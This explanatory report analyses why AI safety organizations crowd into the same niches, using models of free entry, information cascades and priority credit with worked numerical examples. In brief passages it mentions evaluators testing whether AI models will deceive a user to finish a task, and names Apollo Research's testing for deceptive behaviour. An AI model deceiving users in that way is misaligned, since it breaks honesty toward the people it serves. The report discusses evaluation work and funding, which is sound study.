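# Herding and imitation in research funding as explanations of why AI safety organizations crowd into the same niches

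## What is a crowded research niche, and what needs explaining in AI safety?

Researchers and their funders often crowd into a few kinds of work and leave others almost empty. Economists and sociologists have studied this pattern in science, finance and the drug industry, and have proposed several rival explanations. Some involve imitation, while in others people respond independently to the same opportunity. Imitation and independent response look alike from outside, but anyone who wants to change the pattern has to know which is causing it. The question has become practical in AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, because donors with large sums are now looking for new organizations to support.

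AI safety organizations include non-profits, university groups, government institutes, small companies and teams inside AI companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time staff, some 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Philanthropy pays for much of the work outside AI companies. The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $351 million to technical safety, security and training for newcomers in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists a dozen other funders, most of them far smaller. AI companies pay for their own safety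 teams and sometimes for outside testers. Governments run institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and award some research grants.

Evaluators measure what AI models can do and what they are inclined to do. They set a model tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, and record how far it gets. They also test its inclinations, for instance whether it will deceive a user to finish a job. Companies do 68% of this work themselves, by the count in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside evaluators can confirm a company's result, check it by an independent method or supply expertise the company lacks. One outside evaluator, METR, is a non-profit funded by donations that also receives model access and usage credits from the companies it assesses. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for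 Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that companies hold the data, logs and models that testing requires, and so largely decide what gets tested, who tests it and what the public learns.

### Why a count of organizations is not enough

A niche is a kind of work in which organizations compete for the same funders, staff and users. Two groups that test models for hacking ability share a niche, while a group that advises a small country on AI law competes with them very little. Clustering means that many organizations work in one niche, whatever the reason and whether or not effort is wasted. Crowding is the stronger claim that the next organization would do more good in another niche.

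Suppose that ten organizations test AI models and one works on protecting the models from theft. In the first version of the story each tester covers a separate danger, and an eleventh would take up one that nobody has examined, adding 6 units of safety on some agreed scale. A second security group would add 4. Testing is then not crowded, for all its ten organizations. In the second version the eleventh tester would repeat what the first ten already do and add only 1, while the second security group would still add 4. Now testing is crowded. In symbols, with V(n) for the total value that n organizations produce in a niche, niche A is crowded if there is some niche B for which

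V_A(n_A + 1) − V_A(n_A) < V_B(n_B + 1) − V_B(n_B).

The count was ten to one both times, but the value of one more organization changed, and a list of names doesn't show that value. Showing that the ten existing testers do excellent work doesn't help either, since the comparison concerns the eleventh. Even a niche with two organizations can be crowded if a third would only repeat their work.

The counts are also uncertain. McAleese's table lists three organizations under "Evals" and puts Epoch AI under forecasting, although Coefficient Giving describes benchmarking, a form of model testing, as part of Epoch's work. One reader of the analysis objected that it omits safety researchers who do not describe themselves as such, and large parts of the Chinese field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still finds only a "small number" of specialized private evaluators, so whether evaluation has many organizations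 depends on which ones are counted as evaluators.

Herding means choosing something because others chose it, and giving one's own information less weight than it deserves. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) count an investor as herding if she would not have invested on her own judgement but does so after learning that others have. This test is slightly too broad, because a funder may be right to change her mind after seeing a colleague's grant. The problem arises when her own evidence no longer affects her decision. This can happen even if she reasons faultlessly, and it deprives later funders of information they could have used.

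Me-too entry, a term from the drug industry, means entering a field with a product or programme close to one that already exists. The term does not imply a particular motive. A founder may duplicate an existing programme out of imitation, because the market has room for two, or without knowing that the first one exists.

### Five explanations

1. Free entry into a shared prize. Organizations compete for a limited pool of grants, contracts or credit, and each counts its own expected share as a gain even where that share comes out of a rival's pocket. Entry can then continue past the point at which it adds enough to justify the cost, with no imitation by anyone.
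2. Information cascades. Founders or funders choose one after another and treat earlier choices as evidence. After a few choices in the same direction, a newcomer may rationally ignore what she knows herself and follow.
3. Reputational herding by funders. A funder who is wrong alone looks foolish, and one who is wrong in good company looks unlucky. Funders who care about the difference will back what respected colleagues have backed, including projects that they privately doubt.
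4. Imitation between organizations, which sociologists study under the name of isomorphism. New organizations copy established ones because nobody is sure what works, because funders and regulators expect a certain form, or because the staff all learned the trade in the same places.
5. A common shock. A new law, a scientific result or a famous product leads many people to the same choice independently.

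All five explanations predict many similar organizations in one niche, so seeing that a niche is crowded doesn't show which one is right. They differ in what they predict about when organizations arrive, what the people involved privately believe, and what would undo the crowding.

| Explanation | When organizations arrive | What participants privately believe | What would reverse the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
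| Free entry | As the prize grows, until an expected share no longer covers the cost | Entry pays for us, even if the niche has enough organizations | A smaller prize, or rewards tied to what each entrant adds |
| Information cascade | In sequence, soon after a few visible early choices | Opinions differ, and some followers hold evidence against the niche | A little new public evidence, or open exchange of private evidence |
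| Reputational herding | After respected funders have moved | Some funders doubt the niche and back it anyway | Judging funders by their reasoning, so that a lone failure costs less |
| Imitation between organizations | Gradually, while older organizations also grow more alike | A serious organization looks like this | New expectations among funders and regulators, or founders from other backgrounds |
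| Common shock | In a bunch after the event, including people who never saw each other's plans | Each favours the niche on independent grounds | The end of the need that the event created |

### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Researchers who study financial markets have struggled with this problem for decades. When interest rates jump, many funds may sell shares in the same week without copying one another. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding", and a summary by the New York Fed (2015) criticizes empirical studies for simply looking for clustered trades and calling them herding. Bikhchandani and Sharma suggest first removing the effect of public news, then examining the clustering that remains. That clustering could still come from cascades, concern for reputation or the way fund managers are paid, and Bikhchandani and Sharma see little hope of distinguishing these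 causes without data on what the managers expected.

In their hypothetical example, a hundred investors consider an emerging market, and 20 think it worthwhile while 80 do not. If they pooled their opinions, they would stay out. Instead they decide one at a time, and the first few to decide happen to be among the 20 who favor investing. Some of the 80 take those purchases as evidence and follow, which persuades others, until most of the hundred have invested in a market that most of them had thought a bad investment. An observer who saw only the purchases, and not the investors' private beliefs, could not tell this apart from a case in which good news had convinced each of them separately.

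New facts would affect the two situations differently. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) stresses that cascades are fragile because the people in them rely on very little evidence, so a small amount of new information can reverse their choices. The same information would barely affect a hundred investors with good independent reasons. A funder who publishes her private doubts might therefore break a cascade, but she wouldn't sway a group of founders who had all read the same statute.

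Laws could lead founders to choose evaluation independently of one another. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and an Illinois law, SB 315, both refer to third-party evaluation, and that the Illinois law will require large developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028. Someone who had never heard of another evaluator could read that law and start a company. But a 2026 law cannot explain why an organization was founded in 2023 unless the founder anticipated it. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht gives another reason that independent choices might coincide, which is that evaluations seem scientifically neutral, place little burden on industry and offend no political camp.

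Bikhchandani and Sharma regard spurious herding as efficient, which is true of their investors but need not be true of founders. If ten founders respond separately and sensibly to one new law, they may still be six more than the niche needs, because none of them knew about the other nine. A niche can therefore become crowded even when a common shock, rather than imitation, causes the clustering.

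The field's close social ties make it even harder to separate imitation from a common shock. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which Coefficient Giving largely funds, describes researchers and funders who share offices, friends and sometimes homes in a few neighbourhoods, and argues that research "coalesces around a few small clusters" as a result. People this close see one another's choices early enough to imitate them, but they also hear the same news on the same day and may respond to it in the same way independently. The article's main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of interest in it to the views of the AI company Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. He may be right, but showing it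 would require evidence of what other funders and researchers would have chosen without that example, and his remark includes none.

The five explanations are compatible. For example, a law may prompt the first evaluators to form, a cautious funder may direct later money to those same organizations, and newcomers may then copy the first evaluators' methods because companies already accept them.

### Hobbhahn's argument: too few organizations altogether

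In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn argued that the field needed more organizations. He had recently founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and he warned readers that a founder would naturally believe the field had gaps. His evidence came mostly from hiring. He thought Apollo's current applicants alone could staff a handful of new organizations, and training programmes were turning away people who could probably contribute. He guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as much talent as it had room for. The low figure was for people who could do useful work within a month, and the high figure was for those who might need half a year and decent mentoring. He admitted that he had no solid method for either estimate.

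The argument continues that people whom no safety organization hires mostly do no safety work, or take jobs that make AI more capable. A new organization that employs them therefore takes little away from anything else, and more than half of such ventures could fail without much loss. Hobbhahn also wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years, which he doubted existing organizations could manage. He compared the 130,000 people of the Manhattan Project with the 100 to 500 then working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how many people the problem needs, but the case for new organizations holds without it if able people really are idle.

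Critics had told him that the field lacked good research agendas rather than organizations. He answered that a new group could spend a year or so replicating or extending other people's work and find its own ideas later. He was in effect recommending me-too entry, which is sound on his premises. In the second version of the earlier example, an eleventh tester adds 1 unit, while researchers without jobs add nothing. The same team would add 4 units in security, if it had the skills and someone would pay. So a field can have too few organizations overall while one niche is crowded, and an argument for more organizations is not enough to decide where they should go.

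Funders replied in the comments. The officer then responsible for technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy wrote that she would gladly fund some new organizations, but that the foundation set "a different and higher bar" for starting one than for supporting the same person in other ways. She also had no team to help her assess proposals. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller donor, had the impression that several other funders were saving their money, "taking cues from OP" and backing projects that looked obviously safe. Such a bottleneck could explain both why there are few organizations and why those that get funded cluster around familiar work, though two comments are weak evidence for it.

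Coefficient Giving now considers helping to create organizations that ought to exist part of its job. In September 2026, it reported more promising projects than people to work on them, nearly the reverse of the situation Hobbhahn described. If staff are scarce, his premise about opportunity cost is weaker, because the eleventh tester hires people the security group would have hired, and the field gives up 4 units to gain 1.

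Some niches in AI safety are still empty. Luke Muehlhauser's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), written on behalf of Coefficient Giving, says that perhaps most of the activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI have no significant project behind them, let alone several. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries and better specifications of how models should behave. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders, also describes basic problems "that no one owns". Muehlhauser's explanation is that funders receive no promising applications for most of this work, and he is well placed to know what they receive. But founders decide what to propose partly by guessing what the largest funder will like, so the lack of applications may reflect that funder's past choices as much as the founders' interests.

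## How many groups should work on one problem, and why might too many enter?

Too many groups can end up in one niche even if none of them imitates another. Philosophers of science explained how this happens when they studied how scientists should divide themselves among methods. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or guess and build models, and they all agree that photographs give any one chemist better odds. So every chemist takes photographs. If only model-building can reveal the structure, the whole community fails, although each member chose sensibly. A planner would have assigned some of them to model-building in case the photographs failed.

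Kitcher gives each method a return function, p(n), which is the chance that the method succeeds when n people use it. In his simpler case the first few people help most:

p_i(n) = P_i (1 − e^(−kn)).

Here P_i is the chance that method i would succeed with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. He assumes that at most one of the two methods will work. The planner moves people between the methods until one more person would add the same chance of success on either side. With N people in all, that point comes when

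n = (kN + ln P₁ − ln P₂) / 2k

of them use method 1. Take 60 chemists, k = 0.2, and methods with ultimate chances of 60% and 30%. The formula puts 32 people on the better method and 28 on the worse. A method twice as promising gets only four more people, because with about 30 each, both have nearly all the staff they can use.

A chemist who wants the prize for herself does a different sum. Kitcher compares joining a method to buying a lottery ticket. Her chance of winning is the chance that the method succeeds, divided by the number of people using it. If n people now use method 1 and m use method 2, she leaves the first for the second when

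p₂(m + 1)/(m + 1) > p₁(n)/n.

The planner asks what one more person adds. The chemist asks what an average member gets, and the two answers can be far apart.

### Ten groups and two niches

In this example, ten groups choose between niches A and B. A solution in either niche is worth 100. A group working alone succeeds with probability p, which is 0.3 in A and 0.1 in B. The groups work independently, and a niche goes unsolved only if every group in it fails, so at least one of n groups succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. When a niche is solved, each group in it has an equal chance of the credit, which is also worth 100.

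| Groups in niche | A: total value | A: added by last group | A: share per group | B: total value | B: added by last group | B: share per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 | 19.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 65.7 | 14.7 | 21.9 | 27.1 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 76.0 | 10.3 | 19.0 | 34.4 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 83.2 | 7.2 | 16.6 | 41.0 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
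| 6 | 88.2 | 5.0 | 14.7 | 46.9 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 91.8 | 3.5 | 13.1 | 52.2 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 94.2 | 2.5 | 11.8 | 57.0 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 96.0 | 1.7 | 10.7 | 61.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 97.2 | 1.2 | 9.7 | 65.1 | 3.9 | 6.5 |

The planner uses the "added by last group" columns to put five groups in each niche, for a total value of 83.2 + 41.0, or about 124. Moving a group from B to A would gain 5.0 in A but lose 6.6 in B, and moving one from A to B would gain 5.9 in B but lose 7.2 in A.

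Each group chooses the problem where its own expected share is larger, as shown in the "share per group" columns. Suppose the groups arrive one at a time. The first chooses A, where it expects 30 rather than 10. The second also chooses A, where it expects 25.5. The ninth still chooses A, because it expects 10.7 there and 10 in B. The tenth would get only 9.7 in A, so it chooses B. After that, no group gains by moving, because a group leaving A would drop from 10.7 to 9.5 and the group in B would drop from 10 to 9.7. The total value is 96.0 + 10.0, or about 106.

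Free entry therefore loses 18 units, roughly 15% of what the same ten groups could have produced. A's chance of success rises from 83% to 96%, while B's falls from 41% to 10%. No group copied another or misjudged the odds, and the order of arrival made no difference.

### Business stealing

The ninth group in A expects to collect 10.7, but its arrival raises A's total by only 1.7. The other 8.9 comes from the eight groups already there, whose shares fall from 11.8 to 10.7 each. Economists use the term "business stealing" for the part of an entrant's reward that comes from existing organizations rather than from new value.

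Mankiw and Whinston gave the standard account in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986). In their model, each company pays a fixed cost to enter a market and then sells at a price above its production cost. Some of a newcomer's customers would have bought from an older company anyway, so the newcomer gains more from entering than society does, and too many companies enter. This holds when all the companies sell the same thing. When products differ, a newcomer also adds variety, which may be worth more to customers than they pay for it. This second effect can outweigh the first, leaving the market with too few companies. An eleventh tester who takes up an unexamined danger adds this kind of variety.

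The ten groups had to enter one niche or the other, and they had no start-up cost. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models a race that scientists can stay out of, with a start-up cost for those who join. In one example, three scholars of unequal strength could decipher a newly found inscription. The prize is 20, the start-up cost is 4, and time spent on the inscription is taken from other work. Alice, the strongest, would expect to gain 11 if she worked alone. If Bob joins, he expects to gain 1, and her expected gain falls to 6. Carol, the weakest, then stays out because she would expect to lose about 0.8.

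Bob gains by entering, but his entry leaves the two of them 4 worse off in total, which is exactly his start-up cost. It also shortens the expected wait for an answer by a third. Whether his entry is wasteful depends on how much everyone else values having the answer sooner. For an old inscription, they probably don't value it much. In an epidemic, Bob's entry might be well worth the cost, and the planner would want Carol to enter as well.

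### When competition for credit helps

Competition for credit produces better results than the approach of Kitcher's high-minded chemists, who ignore the prize and use the method with the best odds. Ten groups reasoning this way would all choose A and produce 97. Ten credit-seeking groups produce 106, because each group's share of the credit in A shrinks as more join, until one chooses B instead. Competition for credit therefore spreads groups out more than if everyone picked the most promising niche, but less than a planner would. Whether it deserves blame for crowding or praise for diversity depends on which of these it is compared with.

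In Kitcher's own case, the credit-seekers do nearly as well as the planner. They settle close to n = P₁N/(P₁ + P₂), which puts 40 of the 60 chemists on the better method instead of the planner's 32, but this lowers the chance that the community finds the structure only from 89.8% to 89.4%. With 20 chemists, the second method is already almost at its maximum chance of success, so eight more would add little. In the ten-group example, work on B is slow and extra groups would help a lot, so the same kind of bunching does much more harm.

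Philosophers have applied the same reasoning to the priority rule, the custom in science that the first discoverer gets nearly all the credit. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) defends the rule as a way of allocating scientists among research programmes, although it can seem harsh and even wasteful to give a team nothing for years of work because it finished a week late. As *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider 2021) summarizes the argument, scientists weigh a programme's odds of success against the credit they could expect from it, so they spread out, with more of them joining the programmes that look more promising. Strevens thinks the rule works especially well where a second success would add little to the first.

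The ten-group numbers can illustrate this last condition. Suppose A and B are two routes to one discovery, worth 100 however many groups reach it. Each group now has better odds in A whatever the others do, so all ten go there and somebody succeeds with probability 97.2%. The planner agrees, because sending one group to B would lower that probability to 96.4%, and an even split would lower it to 90%. Free entry wasted 18 units when the niches held separate prizes. Now it wastes nothing. (This assumes that A's groups fail independently. If route A might be a dead end for everybody, Kitcher's argument for insurance returns.)

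Kitcher also found a case where credit-seekers do no better than his high-minded chemists. Some methods produce very little until enough people work on them, and then results come quickly. Suppose 100 scientists all use method 1, which has a 50% chance of success, while method 2 has a 40% chance, but only with 30 people. On Kitcher's formula for such methods, a scientist who switches to method 2 alone has about a 0.13% chance of the prize, against 0.5% if she stays. So nobody switches, although the community would gain if 30 did. If five switch together, each has a 0.59% chance, which is better than staying, and others have reason to follow. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once. A donor that pays for several founders to start on a neglected problem at the same time could have the same effect.

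Larger rewards can also draw groups to a neglected problem. In the ten-group example, doubling the credit for solving B produces the planner's five and five, even though the solution is no more useful than before. Bergstrom and colleagues describe related work by Kleinberg and Oren, who showed that dividing credit in a way that looks unfair can improve how researchers are distributed across problems, but that in some cases no adjustment of credit will produce the best distribution. Whoever sets the rewards must also know roughly how neglected B is, because tripling its credit would send seven groups there and reduce the total value to about 118.

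### Why credit can still pull too many into one field

Strevens returned to the priority rule in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) to ask how it might fail. His "herding" is crowding in this report's terms, because it covers any case in which a programme has far more researchers than the optimum, whether or not they imitated one another.

One cause of overcrowding that Strevens considers is a shared bias toward a kind of programme. If scientists overrate it, more of them join than its merits justify. Each arrival lowers what the next can expect, but he concedes that this competition only weakens the effect of the bias and cannot remove it. In the ten-group example, if the groups overrated A's credit by only 5%, the tenth would expect 10.2 there and would join the other nine.

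Overlapping goals cause a different problem. Strevens's example is two cures for one disease, which together do more good than either alone but less than the sum of their separate benefits. If each discoverer still gets full credit for a cure, work on the two cures will attract more researchers than their combined value justifies.

He also doubts that funders can do much about it. The US National Science Foundation tries to draw people into neglected areas, and grants decide where many junior posts exist. But he considers its power over who works on what "minuscule" compared with that of the imaginary planner he calls the Superintendent.

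Rubin and Schneider dispute the assumption that credit goes to whoever was first. Scientists hear of discoveries through colleagues and credit the person they hear about, and news from a well-connected scientist travels faster. Rubin and Schneider simulated communities of 100 people in which two members make the same discovery at the same moment. Members of the group that had dominated the field early on won the credit 42.3% of the time against members of a group that arrived later, and lost it 16.7% of the time. The rest were ties. The equal share in the table is therefore unrealistic. As the ninth entrant in A, a well-connected group can expect more than 10.7, and an outsider can expect less. Rubin and Schneider conclude that this unequal credit can move the division of labour away from the optimum. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, also objects that the rule of crediting whoever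 was first discourages scientists from checking a finding by repeating it.

In *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), Hopenhayn and Squintani extend the argument to innovators who can move on to a new problem once somebody has solved the old one. They find that competition puts too much effort into "hot" areas, those with the highest returns. Part of the reason is business stealing, as in niche A. The other part is that nobody owns an unsolved problem, so nobody has a reason to leave a good one for later, when it would still be worth solving and people might be free to work on it. The innovator who solves it today gains the whole reward, while the loss of a good open problem falls on everyone else. Fishermen empty a shared lake too early for much the same reason. The result does not depend on people overrating hot areas, which really are the most valuable ones.

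### What racing costs in structural biology

These arguments are mostly theoretical, and few researchers have measured how competition for priority affects the work itself. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured this effect among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The field suited their study because biologists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well each proposed structure fits the experimental data. The score measures how carefully a team worked, separately from how important the protein is.

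In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who has started a project chooses how long to work on it, m, so as to maximize

e^(−rm) · P · Q(m) · [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂].

P is the project's potential, and Q(m) is the quality that comes with time. The first term discounts rewards that arrive late. In the bracket, π is the chance of finishing first, θ₁ is the winner's share of the credit, and θ₂ is the runner-up's smaller share. More time improves quality but also gives a rival more time to finish. Promising projects attract more rivals, so the model implies that scientists will do their most hurried and careless work on the most important questions.

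To test this, Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They predicted citations from features that scientists could see in advance, such as the type of protein, its organism and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions were crude but usable, explaining about 18% of the variation in citations. Hill and Stein then compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th, in a sample of about 16,000 structures from university and industry laboratories.

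- Promising proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be the object of a race between teams, against a base of about 6%.
- Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, a reduction of 11%.
- Their quality scores were lower by about 0.7 standard deviations.

Difficulty seems unlikely to explain why structures of more promising proteins were of lower quality. Controlling for the size and complexity of the structure weakened the link by only about 10%, and the link also held within the work of individual lead scientists. Publicly funded consortia, whose job was to cover as many proteins as possible, provide a better check. Their members cared less about being first, and only 19% of their structures ever appeared in a publication, against 83% for other laboratories. As proteins became more promising, quality fell less steeply for the consortia than for other laboratories.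 If difficulty explained the pattern, the two declines should have been equally steep. The consortia worked on smaller and simpler proteins on average, so the comparison is imperfect, but only a rather particular kind of difficulty would produce that difference.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project whose details varied at random, and 309 of the roughly 3,000 they approached replied. Respondents told that a rival was very likely expected to submit after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. They also planned slightly fewer checks, by 3.4% on the researchers' index. Stated plans are weaker evidence than deposited structures, but scientists in the other fields surveyed also said they would hurry if they faced a rival.

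Later teams repaired about three quarters of the lost quality, but the repairs were the expensive part, because a biologist usually cannot improve a poor structure without growing new crystals and starting again. Hill and Stein give the example of a team that could reach a good result in a year but publishes a rough one after six months. A second team then needs a full year to reach the good result, so the field spends eighteen months on work that the first team could have done in twelve. Assuming each structure costs $120,000, they estimate that such repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion when they allow for more uncertainty in the cost per structure.

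That money is the cost of hurrying, and it does not include what the field lost because too few people studied unfashionable proteins, which is the loss in the ten-group example. The two losses may call for opposite remedies. *Race to the bottom*, a policy brief on the research from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), suggests reducing the premium for being first, and notes that some journals now promise to consider papers even when a rival has just published first. This should make scientists hurry less and work more carefully, but the fear of losing the race also sends some of them to other problems. If the ten groups knew that every success would earn full credit, whoever came first, each would expect 30 in A and 10 in B however many groups entered each, and all ten would choose A.

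Real races fall somewhere in between. Hill and Stein found that winners got more attention, but losers were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all (*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, 2023, an earlier version of another study of the same archive).

### Do AI safety organizations behave like this?

Little work in AI safety resembles a race to determine one protein structure. Evaluators have a new model to test every few months, two groups can both do useful work on the same system, and the problem may never be finally solved. The first group to publish a striking result does get some credit, but an organization also depends on its reputation for reliable work. Hill and Stein list three conditions for racing to harm quality: researchers must agree on which projects are promising, they must lose something by finishing second, and quality must come from steady effort rather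 than sudden breakthroughs. The first and third plausibly hold for evaluation, but the second is doubtful. An evaluator whose access to a model ends on release day will hurry to meet the company's timetable, even without a rival. So the biology figures are no guide to how much harm competition does in AI safety, which also lacks an objective score for the quality of a study.

Business stealing can happen without a discovery, as long as organizations share something scarce. Suppose donors set aside $60 million a year for a niche and each organization needs $4 million a year to survive. The niche can then support fifteen organizations, whether or not the fifteenth adds anything. If donors give more whenever a good new group appears, the newcomer takes less money from the others. Coefficient Giving's rapidly growing budget suggests that this is now partly true. But the same donor reports that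 suitable people are scarcer than good projects, and a new evaluator that hires twenty experienced testers has probably taken some of them from other evaluators. Access to unreleased models is also scarce, since companies choose whom to admit.

Founders also say that they want to reduce the danger from AI, and it would be cynical to dismiss this. Hobbhahn's case for new organizations depended on what their staff would otherwise be doing, which a planner would also ask. Suppose each of the ten groups gives equal weight to its share of the credit and to the value it adds. Seven then settle in A and three in B, for a total of about 119, which recovers about 70% of the loss.

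It does so only if each founder subtracts what would have happened without her. A founder who asks only "how likely is my organization to do something useful?" gets 0.3 in A and 0.1 in B, however many others are there. Ten such founders would all choose A, like Kitcher's high-minded chemists, and produce 97, less than ten who cared only about credit. To estimate what she would add, a founder must know who else is working in the niche, who is about to start, and how good they are. People planning new organizations often keep their plans quiet, so even a conscientious founder may misjudge her impact.

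The timing of payment is the largest departure from the theory. The priority rule, as Strevens defines it, rewards only achievement, but a foundation grant pays for effort and talent in advance. The founder of the ninth group in A no longer needs to worry about winning a ninth of the credit, because she receives a salary either way. If a donor judges each proposal by its own chance of success, every applicant in A looks three times as good as any applicant in B, and the incentive that sent the tenth group to B disappears. If the donor considers what each proposal adds to the groups it already supports, it will stop at five groups in A.

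Coefficient Giving pays for so much of the independent work in AI safety that few groups could crowd a niche for long against its wishes. It therefore has far more of the Superintendent's power than Strevens thinks the National Science Foundation has. Free entry explains why founders might want to start a ninth group in A, but someone still has to agree to fund it. The donor may have overestimated what a ninth group would add, received no good proposal for B, or taken the first eight groups as evidence that A was the right choice.

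## Can newcomers who each reason well still follow one another into the wrong niche?

A founder who sees eight organizations in a niche has some reason to think well of it. Their founders presumably looked into the niche first, so she can learn from their choices without knowing what they found. In 1992 economists showed that a long line of people can each reason correctly in this way and still end up in the wrong place, even though together they hold ample evidence for the right one. Banerjee published one model of these information cascades that year, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published another in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

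In both models, people choose one after another. Each may have some private evidence, which economists call a signal, and can see what earlier people chose but not why. Nobody gains by conforming or worries about how a lone mistake would look, though funders may well have that worry. The reward for a good choice doesn't depend on how many others make it.

In Banerjee's model, people are looking for one point on a line. Some have no evidence, and others have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless, but they cannot tell which. Because only an exact hit is rewarded, anyone who sees an earlier person's choice does better to copy it than to choose a point nearby. The other model has only two options, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

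### Why the third founder ignores her own research

Suppose founders choose between testing AI models and protecting them from theft. One niche is better, and at the start each looks equally likely to be. Every founder does her own research, which points to the better niche 70% of the time, and founders' mistakes are independent. When all her evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own research.

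The first founder has only her own research to go on. It favours testing, so she starts a testing group, and everyone can work out what she found. If the second founder's research also favours testing, she chooses testing too. If it favours security, the evidence is evenly split, so she follows her own research and starts a security group. Either way, her choice reveals what she found.

Now suppose that both have chosen testing, and the third founder's research favours security. She knows of two findings for testing and one against. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the odds that testing is better are

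(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.147 / 0.063 = 7/3,

which is a probability of 70%. She would be unwise to back her own research against those odds, so she starts a testing group. She would have done the same if her research had favoured testing, and so her choice reveals nothing about what she found. The fourth founder sees three testing groups but has learned only what the third already knew. She reasons in the same way and reaches the same decision, and so does the fiftieth.

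If the first two founders had split, their findings would have cancelled out and the third would have been in the position of the first. The founders can therefore be taken in pairs. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and they split with probability 0.42, in which case the process starts again. If w is the chance that everyone eventually settles in the wrong niche, then

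w = 0.09 + 0.42w, so w = 0.09 / 0.58, or about 16%.

For research of any accuracy p, the same steps give the chance of a cascade into the wrong niche as (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²). Cascades also start quickly, with an 82% chance that one has begun by the time the fifth founder chooses and a 99% chance by the eleventh.

Twenty founders who pooled their findings and went with the majority would be wrong only about 3% of the time. Founders who follow one another are wrong more often because followers never reveal their own evidence. If security is the better niche but the first two founders both choose testing, about 13 of the next 18 will have evidence for security, but all 18 will still open testing groups.

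Each founder who follows is choosing sensibly. If she relied on her own research, she would be wrong 30% of the time, and following the others cuts that risk almost by half. But her choice then doesn't reveal what she learned, so later founders can't use it. As with business stealing, she has no reason to count what others lose.

### What makes a wrong cascade more likely

The 16% depends on what founders do when the evidence is balanced. In the original model they toss a coin, so some second founders join the first despite having found evidence against her choice, and the third cannot tell them from those who agreed. With research that is right 70% of the time, this raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 25%. A founder who insists on her own idea therefore helps those who choose after her. In a model by Bernardo and Welch, overconfident entrepreneurs improve later decisions for this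 reason, according to a 2024 review of the theory by Bikhchandani and colleagues in the *Journal of Economic Literature*.

A first founder who is slightly better informed than the rest can make the group more likely to err. Suppose the first founder's research is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Because the first founder's finding is slightly more reliable, the second founder follows it even when her own research disagrees. Everyone after her does the same, so the whole group relies on one person's research, and the chance that they settle on the wrong niche rises from 16% to 29%. A public report that is right 71% of the time has the same effect if it appears before anyone has chosen. The review mentions an old remedy from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted in reverse order of seniority so that the junior ones spoke before they knew their elders'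 views.

The model also assumes that research is free. If it costs even a little, the second founder won't do any. At best she would find evidence against the first founder's choice, and the resulting tie would leave her no better off than if she had followed. The third founder and everyone after her reason the same way, so they all copy the first.

A planner could help later founders choose better by having some early founders choose independently. If the first nine choose without seeing one another's choices and later founders see all nine, the later ones settle in the wrong niche only about 6% of the time. The drawback falls on the nine, who are each wrong 30% of the time.

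| How the founders decide | Chance that later founders settle in the wrong niche |
|---|---|
| Each relies on her own research | 30% |
| Research costs a little, so all copy the first founder | 30% |
| The first founder is right 71% of the time, and all copy her | 29% |
| Each sees earlier choices and tosses a coin when the evidence is tied | 25% |
| Each sees earlier choices and follows her own research when the evidence is tied | 16% |
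| The first nine choose in isolation, and later founders see their choices | 6% |
| Twenty founders pool their research | 3% |

### Why a small disclosure can reverse a cascade

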